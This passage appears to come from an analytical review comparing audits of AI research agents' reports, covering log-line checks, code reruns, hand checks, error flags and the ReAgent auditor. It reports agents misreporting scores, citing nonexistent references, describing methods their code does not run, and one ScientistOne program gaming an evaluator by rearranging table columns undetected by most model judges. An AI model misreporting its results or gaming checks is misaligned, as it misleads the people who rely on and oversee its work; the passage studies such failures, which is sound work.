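Suppose an agent invents a number and the log contains 5,000 values. If those values are spread evenly over six powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier calculation of chance matches, a window of ±5% around the invented number covers log₁₀(1.05/0.95)/6, or about 0.7%, of the range, so the number would match about 36 values by chance.

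If the agent must name one line and each line holds three values, the chance of a match falls to about 2%. ScientistOne's program also searches the three lines above and below the named one, probably to allow for miscounted lines. Searching these 21 values raises the chance to about 14%, still far lower than when searching the whole log. These lower odds don't apply if the model writes a number first and then looks for a line to fit it, because it can choose from all 36 matches.

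A match can also come from the wrong line. In the invented solubility report, the value given for B is 0.41, which is 8% above the tool's 0.38 and fails when checked against B's own line. It passes anyway because the search finds 0.41 in A's output, on the line above.

Experiment logs can easily cause the same problem, because neighbouring lines may record successive versions of one program, with scores a few per cent apart. The check as described also does not account for what the numbers measure.

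### Rerunning the code from 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also ran an audit that doesn't rely on tags. They had ScientistOne and four other research agents write 15 papers each, all using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model extracted the headline score from each paper, and the researchers ran the submitted code five times on the benchmark's official evaluator. A score passed if it was within 1% of the rerun, or within three standard deviations where the evaluator's own results varied more than that. They left out one of the five tasks because its score depends on hardware speed, so each agent has 12 scores.

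Language models also judged whether the paper described the method in the code, and database searches tested whether its references exist.

| Agent | Scores reproduced | Method matches code | References that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
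| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |

The rerun is better evidence than the log-line rate because it doesn't depend on what the writer said about its sources. A log-line check would also miss some of the failures. In one AI Scientist-v2 paper, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an experiment on a different version of the program. If the writer had tagged the log line for that version, the number would have matched exactly. AI Scientist-v2 made the same mistake in four of its seven failing papers.

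One of AutoResearchClaw's papers reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a task scored from 0 to 1. The agent had computed this number, but as an internal measure rather than the task score.

The two parts of the study also apply different standards. Across all five tasks, the researchers confirmed 22 score errors by the other agents. Thirteen were plain differences in value, nine of them within 5%. Those nine counted as errors, but they are small enough to pass the check that produced ScientistOne's 98.1%.

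The perfect score covers one number from each of 12 papers, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%. ScientistOne's builders also adapted the other agents to the benchmark. They had to rewrite all of AI Scientist-v2's stage goals because it kept trying to train neural networks. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on method descriptions.

People reviewed every failure on scores and references, but nobody searched systematically for errors that the audit had missed, and it missed at least one. The audit also checked for code that breaks the rules of the task and recorded no violations by ScientistOne. Yet the code for one of ScientistOne's database papers raises the score by rearranging table columns in a way the evaluator does not detect. Only one of five model judges flagged it, and a violation needed three votes.

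### DataSTORM: fifty numbers checked by hand

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a smaller test in *DataSTORM*, in which a person did the checking. DataSTORM is a Stanford system that writes reports from web pages and large databases, which it queries in SQL. Before finishing a report, the system uses a language model to check each section against the cited sources and revises the claims that fail.

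The test used reports on armed conflicts, based on a database of 1.6 million events. The researchers randomly selected 50 numbers with SQL query citations from 18 reports. One of the system's authors then inspected each query and the table it returned.

| Question | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number correctly reflect the cited table? | 43 (86%) | 5 (10%) | 2 (4%) |
| Does the query answer the question it was written for? | 47 (94%) | 0 | 3 (6%) |

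With only 50 numbers, the 95% intervals are about 74% to 93% for the 86% figure and about 4% to 21% for the 10% figure. The real uncertainty is probably larger because errors may cluster in certain reports.

The reports contained unfaithful numbers even though the queries were mostly right and each number cited the table it was supposed to come from. The system made these errors when it wrote sentences from the tables, and its fact-checking step did not prevent them.

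The sample doesn't cover numbers taken from web pages, and about a third of the claims in DataSTORM's reports don't come from the database.

Two numbers can also pass this test separately and still be wrong to compare. For example, two queries might define "political violence" by different database columns, so their totals count different events. DataSTORM has a module that looks for such differences. When GPT-5 grouped queries about the same concept in ten reports, an average of 55% of the groups had equivalent definitions with the module, compared with 41% without it.

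### YouRA: how many flags were real errors

Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, measured how often errors flagged in papers were real, rather than how often the papers' claims were correct. Their agent, YouRA, keeps its hypotheses, results and pointers to evidence in a shared file, and a reviewing step compares the draft's numbers with the recorded results. To see what errors remained, they collected 90 machine-learning papers, 30 each by YouRA and two other agents. Four language models flagged 1,385 possible errors in the papers.

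Three people assessed 270 of the flags, 90 for each agent, and upheld 203 (75.2%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 80%). The rate varied a lot between categories. The intervals below are simple binomial ones calculated from the published counts:

| Type of flag | Upheld | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| method described in the paper but not carried out | 92 of 102 | 90% | 83–95% |
| faked experimental result | 64 of 85 | 75% | 65–83% |
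| mathematical error | 15 of 21 | 71% | 50–86% |
| missing or incorrect citation | 32 of 62 | 52% | 39–64% |

A quarter of the flags for faked results, the category closest to a check of numbers against tool outputs, were false alarms. Almost half of the citation flags were also false alarms, so deleting every flagged reference would remove many real ones.

People also disagreed about what counts as an error. A fourth person relabelled 90 of the flags and agreed with the first label on 69 (kappa 0.54). The two annotators who labelled numbers in *Beyond fabrication* reached a kappa of 0.89, but they had a narrower question and written rules for it.

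The 75% is the share of flags that were correct across three agents, not a pass rate for YouRA's papers. The share for YouRA's papers alone was almost the same (68 of 90). Nobody checked the statements that the models hadn't flagged, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

Woo and colleagues also estimated the number of real errors by multiplying the number of flags on each agent's papers by the share upheld. The estimates are 317 for YouRA, 298 for AI Scientist V2 and 429 for MLR-Agent. YouRA's total is about 11 errors per paper, or fewer if several models flagged the same error. The difference between YouRA and AI Scientist V2 could easily be due to chance, so the shared file and reviewing step didn't measurably reduce errors compared with that agent. YouRA did have significantly fewer errors than MLR-Agent.

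### Beyond the Text: checking the code and running it

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built an auditor called ReAgent that both reads and runs a research agent's code, and tested it on the work of another team's agent, AutoSOTA. It does both because code can implement the method described in the paper without producing the reported result, or reproduce the result with a different method.

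ReAgent turns each claim in a report into a structured record of the method, dataset, settings, metric and result. It finds the matching code and looks for problems such as missing methods, hard-coded results or test answers that leaked into training. For claims that need an experiment, it writes a plan and runs the code. It is allowed to fix a file path or a software setting but not to change the method. It labels each experiment as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced, and counts only "matched" as support.

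AutoSOTA's developers released 188 repositories, each of which should contain a report, code and results. Shen and colleagues excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, and used the other 96. Three Claude models proposed possible faults in the code, and three authors checked them. The authors also inspected the repositories where the models had found nothing, and concluded that 28 of the 96 had at least one problem.

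They compared ReAgent with the coding agent Codex and with Static-Audit, a code check adapted from earlier work on the faults of AI research systems. All three used GPT-5.4. The first two columns below follow from the published accuracy and recall:

| Auditor | Faulty repositories flagged (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged (of 68) | Accuracy, code check | Accuracy, execution check | Both verdicts correct |
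|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 78.1% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 41.7% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 31.3% | not tested | not tested |

ReAgent is clearly the best of the three, but 16 of its 39 flags for faulty code (41%) are false alarms. An auditor that never flagged anything would be right about the code in 68 of the 96 repositories (71%), which is better than both baselines and about seven points below ReAgent. Static-Audit flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, partly because it was designed to find different faults.

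The strongest argument for combining the two checks comes from eight repositories whose reported results could be reproduced, even though the code didn't do what the report described. A check that only ran the code would have accepted all eight, but ReAgent's code check caught seven. One report credited a technique with reducing error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. Comparing 0.1539 with the log would not expose that mistake.

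A report that fails the execution check isn't necessarily wrong. In another repository, the report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could reproduce only 30.66. The full experiment couldn't run because the file that should have held the trained model was a web page. ReAgent correctly labelled the case "blocked", but in the accuracy figures "blocked" counts the same as "mismatched", because neither result supports the claim.

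The scoring also gives each repository one yes-or-no verdict on its code, so a report with one bad claim counts the same as a report with ten, and an auditor can get credit for flagging a faulty repository for the wrong reason. The 96 repositories don't represent all of AutoSOTA's output, since the excluded ones may have had more or fewer problems.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

It would be easy to put 98%, 86%, 75% and 71% in order and conclude that ScientistOne writes the most reliable reports. But the percentages count different things:

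| Test | Sample | Who decided | What counts as a success | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, log lines | all numbers that a program extracted from 15 of their agent's papers | the same program | the number is within 5% of a value near the tagged line | claims without a valid source tag |
| Meng and colleagues, reruns | one score from each of 60 papers by five agents | the benchmark's evaluator, with people reviewing failures | the score is within 1% of the rerun, or within its noise | all other numbers, and one task |
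| Liu and colleagues | 50 numbers drawn at random from 18 reports | one author | the number reflects the cited table | numbers that cite no SQL query |
| Woo and colleagues | 270 flags on papers by three agents | three people | the flag is a real error | everything without a flag |
| Shen and colleagues | 96 repositories from one agent | the authors | both of the auditor's verdicts agree with theirs | 92 repositories that they couldn't audit |

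A hypothetical report shows how much these definitions can change the result. Suppose it contains 100 numbers, of which 78 are correct, 12 are wrong and 10 have no source. Nine of the wrong numbers are within 5% of a value near the line they cite.

- The log-line check drops the ten numbers without a source and passes 87 of the other 90, or 97%.
- A person who compares the same 90 numbers with their sources accepts 78, or 87%.
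- A language model flags 12 numbers as errors, and reviewers uphold nine of the flags, or 75%.
- A repository-level audit finds at least one false claim and marks the whole report as faulty.

All four results describe the same report, but improvements would affect them differently. If the agent made fewer mistakes, the first two rates would rise, while the share of flags upheld could fall, as it would for NabaOS when errors are rare. A more careful language model would raise that share without any change to the report.

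The audits also cover different subject matter. ScientistOne's papers report scores from fixed evaluators, DataSTORM's reports give counts of events in a database, and the other two tests use machine-learning experiments. To compare the agents, someone outside the teams would have to give them the same tasks, sample numbers from every report in the same way, including numbers without a source, and label them all by the same rule.
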